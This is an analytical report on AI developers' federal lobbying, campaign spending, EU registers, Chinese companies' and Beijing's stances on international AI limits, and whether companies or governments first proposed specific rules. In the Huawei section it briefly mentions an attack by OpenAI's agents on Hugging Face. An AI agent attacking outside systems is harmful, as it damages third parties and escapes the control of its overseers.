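The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars, with quarterly amounts in brackets. The OpenAI figures up to 2025 are from Ithildin, whose number for the last quarter of 2025 matches OpenAI's own filing. Anthropic's figures are from Legilist, an online database that copies them from the company's filings. The remaining figures for 2026 come from press reports on the filings, including Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying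 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 (last quarter only) | No lobbyists of its own | Usually over 3 a quarter | 19.3 |
| 2024 | 1.76 (0.34, 0.48, 0.43, 0.51) | 0.72 (0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.25) | Usually over 3 a quarter | 24.4 |
| 2025 | 2.99 (0.56, 0.62, 0.92, 0.89) | 3.13 (0.36, 0.92, 1.01, 0.84) | 3.6 in the third quarter | 26.3 (5.8 in the third quarter) |
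| January to September 2026 | 3.75 (1.02, 1.20, 1.53) | 5.64 (1.56, 1.97, 2.11) | 2.9 and 3.57 in the first two quarters | 19.0 (7.1, 5.99, 5.9) |

Anthropic spent about 21 times as much on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024. It began hiring outside firms in March 2023, a year before it registered its own lobbyists. OpenAI's spending rose about four and a half times over the same period as Anthropic's 21-fold increase. Meta spent twice as much in the first nine months of 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, but it also lobbies on privacy, child safety and much else, so its total doesn't measure how much it cared about AI rules. Meta and Google's parent Alphabet had 174 lobbyists between them in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

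The companies spend little on lobbying for their size. Anthropic's lobbying spending in its record quarter was about 0.0025% of what it raised in its stock market listing that November. Lobbying at this level is therefore not much of a sacrifice, and a rise in spending mainly shows that a company has more business with the government.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose most when it had urgent business in Washington. It more than doubled in the second quarter of 2025, while Congress debated the ban on state AI laws. It rose by 86% in the first quarter of 2026, when the company was in a dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military uses of Claude. Its filing for that quarter listed military procurement, its acceptable use policy and "supply chain risk", a label the department had used against it. A forecaster who saw only the record total might have assumed that Anthropic was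 lobbying for safety law, when the dispute was over government contracts.

Estimates for the whole industry are even harder to interpret, because almost every industry now has some interest in AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) also counts lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, so its numbers would include a carmaker that has no view on frontier models.

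### The issues OpenAI and Anthropic listed

The count below covers three complete filings. Each distinct entry counts once, even if the company repeats it under several headings. An entry counts under each subject its wording names, and one that says only "artificial intelligence" counts under none. The testing category includes safety standards and oversight, and the energy category includes connections to the power grid.

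| Subject | OpenAI, last quarter of 2025 | Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct entries | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Export controls | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Testing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Energy | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Copyright | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption of state laws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| International agreements or bodies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Export controls are the largest of these subjects for Anthropic, and the counting rule slightly understates them. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names the Chip Security Act, a bill about tracking chips sold abroad, but doesn't mention exports. Counting the bill under export controls would raise the total to six.

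The MATCH Act, which Anthropic listed that quarter, is the closest thing to an international item. It would press allied countries to match U.S. controls on chipmaking equipment. Like the other chip controls, it would not limit how anyone develops AI.

Partial records from earlier years show the same interests. According to Ithildin, OpenAI's filing for the last quarter of 2024 named a bill on deceptive AI in election campaigns and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised copies. The site's summary of the issues OpenAI has lobbied on since 2023 also includes copyright, preemption, energy and data centres, but no international body. Congress.wiki, drawing on filings up to January 2026, lists chip exports and government procurement among the subjects that an outside firm, Aquia Group, lobbied on for Anthropic.

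The zeros for preemption show that a filing can omit subjects lobbyists probably discussed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws, and in the last quarter of that year Congress again considered overriding those laws. It would be surprising if OpenAI's lobbyists never discussed preemption, yet the filing doesn't mention it. They may also have discussed international rules and recorded both subjects under "Artificial intelligence".

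The absence of international items from OpenAI's filings is therefore weak evidence that it put little effort into them. Anthropic's is stronger evidence, because a company that names 25 issues, including a commission on the future economy, would probably have named an international agreement if it had spent much effort on one. The form allows such entries, since in July 2026 another organisation listed the monitoring of advanced AI development abroad.

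The silence in the filings suggests that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made an international limit a main request of its lobbyists in Washington, at a time when Altman was proposing first an agency, while in Delhi, and then a forum, at the G7. But even Anthropic's silence does not prove that it opposed international rules or never mentioned them. Lobbyists mostly work on what legislators are considering, and Congress had no AI treaty before it. Meetings with the British government or the UN would not appear in the filings.

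The filings for the third quarter of 2026 came a little closer to the companies' public statements. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, security tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Asking for that protection is a practical but narrow step towards a coordinated slowdown, because the protection would not by itself let companies agree on a limit.

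That quarter, OpenAI also contacted the State Department, which handles negotiations with other governments. Its lobbyists might have discussed Altman's proposed forum, chip exports or an overseas data centre. In the quarter when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic listed children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity as lobbying topics.

Filings for October to December, when both companies proposed limits on development, are not due until January 2027. If either company's filing lists an international agreement, that would be more informative than another essay, because it would show that the company had spent staff time discussing the subject with people who could act on it.

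### Influence outside the filings

Much of what companies do to shape policy never appears in disclosure filings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts described six main ways the industry tries to influence that policy.

| Channel | Interviews in which it came up | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
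| Advocacy | 13 | Pressing officials directly, including by lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or otherwise shaping research and researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials know about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Relying on the prestige of companies and their leaders |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |

Lobbying filings record only part of the second channel. They can miss agenda-setting, which the experts raised most often, because it can happen in a blog post or at a dinner. For example, OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency led people to argue about future superintelligence and how closely to copy nuclear inspections, at a time when existing models already needed rules. OpenAI may still have made the proposal sincerely.

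The 17 experts interviewed worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. These concerns fit most of what developers did in 2024 and 2025 better than the classic worry about shutting out newcomers. But the figures count only how often the experts mentioned each channel of influence, so they don't measure how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviews also took place before the large increases in spending.

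Lobbying filings can miss important contacts with government, as the executive order of 2 June 2026 shows. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, says that OpenAI backed the order and worked with the White House on it. Axios's summary of OpenAI's filing for that quarter lists copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. A reader could not infer from that list any such work on the government's main policy for testing frontier models. If the group is right, OpenAI backed a voluntary scheme on the same day that it published a plan for compulsory tests.

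In a January 2026 filing with California's secretary of state, OpenAI (2026) named a committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The company's federal lobbying total does not include spending on committees of this kind.

### What the European registers add

Organisations must join the EU's Transparency Register before they can meet senior officials. They report their lobbying costs once a year, in bands instead of exact sums, and list the laws they track. The European Commission separately publishes a list of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. As in the United States, organisations do not have to disclose which clauses they wanted to change.

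Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the EU's lobbying register in October 2025 to estimate that 733 digital companies and associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, less than half of what it spent on federal lobbying in the United States. Europe already had binding rules for frontier models and the United States did not, so Meta had more to gain in Washington, where it could still hope to prevent such rules.

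National registers contain less information. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary first registered as a lobbyist in Germany on 12 April 2024, four months after negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The entry therefore can't show whether OpenAI encouraged the German government's resistance to strict rules in November 2023. The documents TIME obtained from the Commission in 2023 revealed far more, because they included what OpenAI had asked for.

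### Campaign money

Companies and their executives put much larger sums into elections than into lobbying. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. That is nearly seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to September 2026.

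Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025, almost three times what OpenAI has reported spending on federal lobbying since 2023. They gave the money personally, so it should not count as a position of OpenAI.

The super PAC Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. That choice is unusually clear evidence of what its donors opposed, because a lobbying filing would not include their position.

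A year later Brockman signed OpenAI's post calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as AI systems became more dangerous, or he may see no conflict between wanting a national limit on superintelligence and opposing state rules. But a donation to a candidate who supports binding limits would make his new position more believable than the post alone does.

Meta concentrated its campaign money on state elections. After Congress refused to override state AI laws, the company had good reason to care who would write them. Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates in several states, and $20 million into a separate committee for California. The $65 million total is about two and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

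In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The gift is about twice what Anthropic has reported for all its federal lobbying since 2024. Most of the money is still on the side of no regulation, but the gift weakens a complaint by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told Infobae that all of it is.

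Anthropic said the group's aims were transparency from developers, rules for the most serious risks, controls on chip exports, and no preemption of state laws without strong federal safeguards. These aims did not include an international agreement on AI development. Anthropic was willing to spend a lot to elect people who would pass domestic rules, which supports keeping it at step 3 of the commitment scale but gives no reason to move it higher.

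In April Anthropic also set up an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, to give money directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many large companies have such a committee, so having one is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants.

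### Did the money predict results?

Neither side won clearly in the March 2026 primaries. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate backed two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In North Carolina, a committee tied to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who won her primary by roughly one percentage point. The money may have made the difference in a race that close, but so may many other factors.

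These contests and their advertisements also provide little evidence of whether the public wants AI limits. The groups advertised to win seats, and many of their advertisements were about immigration or a candidate's attitude to Trump. A voter could respond to one without knowing that the AI industry had paid for it.

Any list of winners and losers from November has the same problem. Political groups like to support candidates who are likely to win anyway, and more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win. A group that backed only sitting members would look very successful even if its money had no effect. To show that its spending mattered, the group would need its candidates to do better than similar candidates without its support.

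Leading the Future and Anthropic had both supported candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November was neither a defeat for Leading the Future nor a victory for Anthropic. The result probably improved the prospects of an AI law more than any of the committees did. The committees may matter more afterwards, if the $125 million raised by one side makes members of Congress reluctant to sponsor a strict bill.

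Lobbying totals were a poor guide to policy. Meta outspent Anthropic by more than eight to one in 2025, but the Senate still struck out the ban on state AI laws that Meta wanted. Anthropic opposed the ban, but so did many state officials, so its spending doesn't explain the result. Anthropic then lobbied for tighter chip controls, but Trump loosened them. As Exame (2026) rightly notes, the amount a company declares cannot show that it changed a decision.

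The issues listed in the filings were more useful than the spending totals. Anthropic had listed a bill on AI chip sales by March 2026, and bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment by June. In December, Congress was negotiating over bills on the same three subjects. Listing a bill did not mean it would pass, and most of the other bills Anthropic listed made no visible progress. But the filings included subjects that Congress took seriously later in the year. Those subjects did not include an international limit on AI development.

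## Chinese developers and the position of their government

China has no law that makes companies disclose their lobbying, so outsiders cannot count the subjects that DeepSeek or Alibaba raised with officials. The main evidence of what Chinese developers want is the pledges they have signed, the standards they have helped write and a few remarks by executives. Officials helped produce much of this evidence, so it is hard to tell a company's view from the government's.

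### How companies and officials influence each other

American companies lobby legislators who can defeat the president's plans, as senators did when they removed the proposed ban on state AI laws. In China, ministries and Communist Party bodies write most technology rules, and companies lobby them in private. Ministries often publish drafts for comment but seldom publish the comments, so China has no public equivalent of the submissions that American developers sent to the White House in 2025.

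Public opposition is also risky. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. A Chinese company may therefore dislike a rule without saying so.

Even so, regulators do change draft rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, proposed that developers of generative AI guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final rules in July required only effective steps to improve the data, and they exempted models that the public cannot use. The regulator didn't say who had influenced it, but the changes removed some of the duties developers would have found hardest to meet.

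Under these rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, which includes most chatbots. Under official guidance from 2024, companies should test a model with at least 500 questions it ought to refuse and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them.

This registration system is closer than any American or European law to the licence that Sam Altman had requested three months earlier, but it has no capability threshold, and the questions are largely about illegal or politically forbidden content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government think tank that tests models. It found that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious use, while Chinese ones concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, according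 to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. China therefore reached step 3 of the commitment scale a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, but its rules mostly govern what models output.

Companies have more say in technical standards. China's main committee for AI security standards, TC260, includes company engineers, and published standards name the organisations that helped draft them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, amid official alarm about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. A voluntary standard can later become compulsory, so a company that helps write one may be shaping a future law.

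The party and the state also have direct ties to companies. Most large private firms have a party committee, and in 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The government also asks companies for their views. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, mentions that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. Outsiders would not know what Liang said at that meeting, even if it was something the press would have reported had an American executive said it.

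### The pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) sponsored the commitments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides this industry group, and CAICT plays a leading part in it. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the signatories promised to set up teams for safety and risk management, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more and carry out safety research.

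Some of the wording is identical to that of the Seoul pledge, which only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, had signed seven months earlier. Singer reports that its organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. He sees the domestic version as part of a pattern in which Beijing introduces its own version of an idea before endorsing it abroad. In 2023, for example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

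However, the Chinese pledge commits the AIIA's signatories to look for dangers but omits the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Singer suggests that the government did not want to appear to over-regulate AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. The AIIA text also has provisions that the Seoul text lacks, including a line on safety measures for open-source models, which matter more to Chinese developers than to most American ones.

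A few more Chinese companies accepted the Seoul terms. In February 2025 the British government published a longer list of signatories, and MLex (2025) described the increase in Chinese names as significant. Signatories were supposed to publish safety frameworks, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that the Chinese signatories had not done so.

That article also noted DeepSeek's absence from a second round of AIIA commitments in 2025. The absence may mean little, because the new document appears to have been a plan for future work, not a pledge that other companies had signed. That July, DeepSeek and other large companies published reports on how they were carrying out the original commitments, but no independent party seems to have checked those reports.

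The gap in published safety plans is reflected in grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. The table gives results from the institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.

| Developer | Overall score (a C is about 2) | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | B | C+ |
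| OpenAI | 2.31 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | D+ | D- |
| Meta | 1.10 | D | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D | F |

The Chinese companies scored about the same overall as Meta and xAI, so nationality explains less than the two F grades suggest. But Meta and xAI have since improved their frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed them with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, and included no Chinese developer in that group. It linked the improvement to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, which put less pressure on a company that sells mostly in China.

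The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, rather than any of the leading companies, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It covers risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and defines red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that give early warning. The framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

CAICT may know more about these risks than the companies have published. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT released assessments of 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It judged one model's risk controllable, three models low-risk and nine medium-risk; the other two presumably did worse. Most of CAICT's published results don't identify the model, so outsiders can't tell which company has the most reason to fear a stricter rule.

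### What company leaders have said

Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public, and his best-known remarks are about open release. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves that DeepSeek would not keep its models closed, and that secrecy gives a developer only a temporary advantage. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, expressed more worry about the technology at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He said that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should then act as society's defenders, but like Liang, he did not propose a rule.

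When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese developers kept releasing models, 16 of them in one month. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, relaying Nikkei Asia, quotes an engineer on DeepSeek's V4.1 models who did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He was not speaking for the company.

None of the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent is known to have replied to Amodei or backed an international body with power over developers. Observers abroad could easily have missed a remark in a Chinese interview, but American executives were stating their views on these questions prominently.

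They have a commercial reason to avoid the subject. Several release their models openly, so, like Meta, they would lose more than OpenAI from a binding limit on release. Investors are also paying a great deal for their growth. Bloomberg, cited in the same report, put Moonshot's valuation at about $50 billion and said DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

Huawei gave the fullest answer. It makes most of the domestic equipment on which Chinese developers train their models, and it also trains its own. On 17 September, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might perceive risks Chinese developers could not. He concluded that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese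 AI not powerful enough yet*. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reports that he added that Chinese companies might then feel the same way as the American ones, and that China's mostly open models made its progress easier to see.

Huawei would benefit if Chinese developers bought more computing power, although Xu said the company could not make enough equipment to meet existing demand. His argument also has a weakness, because Chinese officials don't have to wait for an accident in China when they can read about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Still, he did not dismiss the American warnings as a trick, and he made a testable prediction that Chinese developers will become more worried as their models improve.

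If he is right, the American plan to secure a large lead before negotiating would inadvertently delay the moment when Chinese developers see the danger for themselves. It could also delay American caution, because nobody has said how large the lead must be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington that question and getting no clear answer.

### What Beijing has asked for

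The Chinese government has been much more forthcoming about international rules than its companies have.

| Date | Step | What Beijing asked for or offered |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Tests matched to the level of risk, human control of AI, no technological monopolies, and UN talks on an international institution to govern AI |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang proposes a world AI cooperation organisation, and China publishes a 13-point action plan | A widely accepted safety framework, open-source cooperation and help for poorer countries |
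| 16 and 17 July 2026 | China and other founding members sign the organisation's agreement, and Xi speaks in Shanghai | "Secure and controllable" AI, coordinated rules and standards, and 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years |
| 14 and 15 September 2026 | The Foreign Ministry answers the calls for a slowdown | Governance by all countries together, without "threat narratives" |
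| 28 September 2026 | The Foreign Ministry comments on the new dialogue with Washington | The UN as the main channel, with direct talks alongside it |

The 2023 initiative went further on paper than anything the American government has accepted, because it supported discussion of an international institution. It did not specify whether that institution could inspect or punish developers. The organisation that China later founded has more modest aims. Its members will coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). The ministry mentioned no limit on what a company may build. It named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other founders, and none of these five has a frontier developer.

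Founding an organisation by treaty requires more of a government than signing a declaration, but from what the ministry has described, this one leaves China at step 2 internationally. Its main value to Beijing may be diplomatic. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman as saying on 5 June that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries". That message would appeal to governments that had no part in the G7's talks on AI later that month.

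Beijing has sent increasingly senior officials to AI meetings. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, a vice minister of science led a delegation of academics to Bletchley in 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented Xi at the Paris summit in February 2025. In July 2026 Xi himself attended the annual AI conference in Shanghai for the first time. His attendance shows that AI matters to him, but it is weak evidence of whether he would support limits on AI, because the conference promotes the Chinese industry as well as covering governance.

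### The reply to calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the essay and his warning that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that AI concerns the welfare of all humanity, and that spreading threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. 吴 and 曹 (2026) reported the exchange for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. Guo responded to the claim that China is a threat but did not say whether China would slow down, or on what terms.

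Recent American accusations probably hardened his tone. Days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless.

Global Times, a state newspaper, was harsher and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, the newspaper accepted in the same commentary that fast-moving AI creates a danger of losing control, and argued that a slowdown excluding China would be pointless. Amodei agrees that a global slowdown needs China. They disagree over his other condition, that democracies keep restricting China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in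 the Los Angeles Times report what such cooperation would look like from Beijing.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said in 联合早报's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* that some of Amodei's measures had legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they delayed China. He suggested starting with narrow risks that neither country wants and both can verify. Rules against AI agents attacking foreign networks might qualify. A limit on training new models would be much harder, since each side would suspect the other of using it to get ahead.

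China was still willing to negotiate after Guo's reply. Six days later, Chinese and American officials discussed AI at trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and within the month the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue. A foreign reporter then asked whether China was giving up its broad multilateral approach for Washington's narrower one. 中評社's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* records Guo's answer that the UN should remain the main channel, and that China would also talk to the United States on the basis of respect and equality. However, Beijing has not offered to limit its own developers, and it has good reason to save that offer until the chip controls are up for negotiation.

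### Do the companies add information?

Much of the evidence fits the view that Chinese companies only repeat the state's line. If they do, a forecaster can skip them and read the ministries' statements instead. A state think tank helped organise the 2024 pledge. The government was promoting AI at the time, and the pledge left out the promise most likely to slow Chinese developers. Xu spoke three days after the Foreign Ministry and reached a conclusion that suited the ministry. No leading Chinese developer seems to have publicly asked for a limit on AI that its government had not already proposed.

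But companies sometimes depart from the official line. In January 2026, while the government was pushing for self-sufficiency in chips, AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had little chance of catching up with the United States and blamed American export controls. An analyst cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which the government was reportedly about to allow. The remarks may have had no effect on the decision, but they showed what the companies wanted.

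The best reason to take company pledges seriously is the AIIA's history. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups made recommendations and drafted an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that these became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in March 2022 and January 2023. A similar interval after December 2024 would put new binding rules between about 2026 and 2028.

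There are some signs of that. China is drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's report on Xu, and CAICT has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 ten government bodies issued rules requiring companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects. This requirement resembles the signatories' promise to create safety teams. However, a 2023 regulation already required such committees for AI research in sensitive areas, so in this case the state acted before the companies.

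CAICT officials led the AIIA's working groups in 2019 and 2020, so the ministry may have been testing its own ideas on the industry. A pledge produced this way can help predict a law even if the companies that sign it have no opinion of their own. The AIIA's documents are therefore worth reading as early drafts of state policy, but a list of signatories adds little to a forecast.

Zhipu could provide a cleaner test of whether company practice can reveal what Beijing will accept. The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that the company was developing a plan for existential risk, and no Chinese ministry is known to have asked for one. If Zhipu publishes a threshold at which it would withhold a model, before TC260 or CAICT proposes anything similar, and a mandatory standard later includes that threshold, the answer would be yes. If the threshold appears first in a state document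 and Zhipu then adopts it, observers could have learned the same thing by watching the state alone.

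## Whether companies or governments moved first

Frontier developers asked for four of the eight rules in the table below before the governments they were addressing had adopted them, and governments moved first on the other four. Only one of the developers' four requests has produced a rule, a transparency law in California. For three of the four rules on which governments moved first, there is no known request from any developer, before or since.

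The number in brackets is the rule's step on the commitment scale. The dates run to 4 December 2026.

| Rule | First clear company request | First government act at that step | Gap in months | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International inspecting agency (5) | 22 May 2023, OpenAI | None | 42 and counting | Company |
| Mandatory testing before release, US (3) | 16 May 2023, OpenAI | None | 42 and counting | Company |
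| Transparency law, US (3) | 5 June 2025, Anthropic | 29 September 2025, California | 4 | Company |
| Agreed limits on pace (2) | 12 September 2026, Anthropic | None | Under 3 and counting | Company |
| Duties on general-purpose models, EU (3) | None | 8 December 2023, EU | No request | Government |
| Chip export controls (no step) | 25 July 2024, OpenAI | October 2022, US | 21 | Government |
| US-China incident channel (1) | None | 25 September 2026, US and China | No request | Government |
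| Human control of military decisions (2) | None | 2022, US, Britain and France, for nuclear weapons | No request | Government |

Chip controls have no step because they restrict a rival's supplies, not how developers build AI. They are in the table because American developers have asked for them more persistently than for any other cross-border rule.

### The coding rules

Four rules produce these dates.

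1. A request is a public statement in which a developer or its chief executive asks for a rule. Asking for lighter treatment doesn't count, and neither does conditional support for a bill.
2. A government acts on the day it settles a text, by signing a law, closing a negotiation or announcing an agreement. Bills, drafts and speeches don't count.
3. The request and the act must be at the same step. A voluntary testing scheme does not answer a request for compulsory tests.
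4. The act must come from the country that the company addressed, at any level of government. If the request was international, or if no company made one, the first act by the United States, the EU, Britain or China counts.

Each of these choices decides the result in at least one row, and a reasonable person could choose differently. For example, the row on testing doesn't count President Biden's order of October 2023, because it required developers to report the results of their safety tests but didn't require them to test. Counting it would put companies five months ahead of governments.

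The one company request that succeeded depends on the fourth rule. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei asked the White House and Congress for a federal transparency standard. Congress did not pass one, and California acted instead. If drafts count, the order also reverses, because the August 2024 text of SB 1047 already required developers to publish their safety protocols, almost ten months before Amodei's article. But Anthropic had asked for publication in its letter three weeks before that text appeared. By then the company and the legislators were in effect editing the same document, so there is no good answer to who moved first.

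Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that OpenAI's founders raised a collective limit on the growth of capabilities in their 2023 post. The table's row on pace leaves this out because they raised it only as an alternative to a government-led project. Including it would make a request less than three months old look like one that governments had ignored for three and a half years.

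The row on military decisions is the hardest to code. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested that a court or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, and he wanted a ban on their use inside the United States. Five months later, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Amodei was asking for domestic law, however, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Because there is no text that can be dated, the row uses the nuclear statement of 2022 instead of recording a five-month company lead.

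### Longer windows and stricter requests

The next table pairs a request with an act only if they happened close enough together that one could plausibly have prompted the other. It shows results for maximum gaps of 6, 12 and 24 months.

It also tries a stricter definition of a request, which requires a developer to publish a plan for a law or back a specific text, and to say who would enforce it.

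| Outcome | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Strict, 6 | Strict, 12 | Strict, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, company first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair, government first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request without an act | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Act without a request | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Too early to tell | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No choice of time window makes the companies look more influential. Widening the window from 6 to 12 months changes nothing under the ordinary rule. At 24 months, chip controls become a pair that the government led, because Altman called for export rules 21 months after Washington introduced them.

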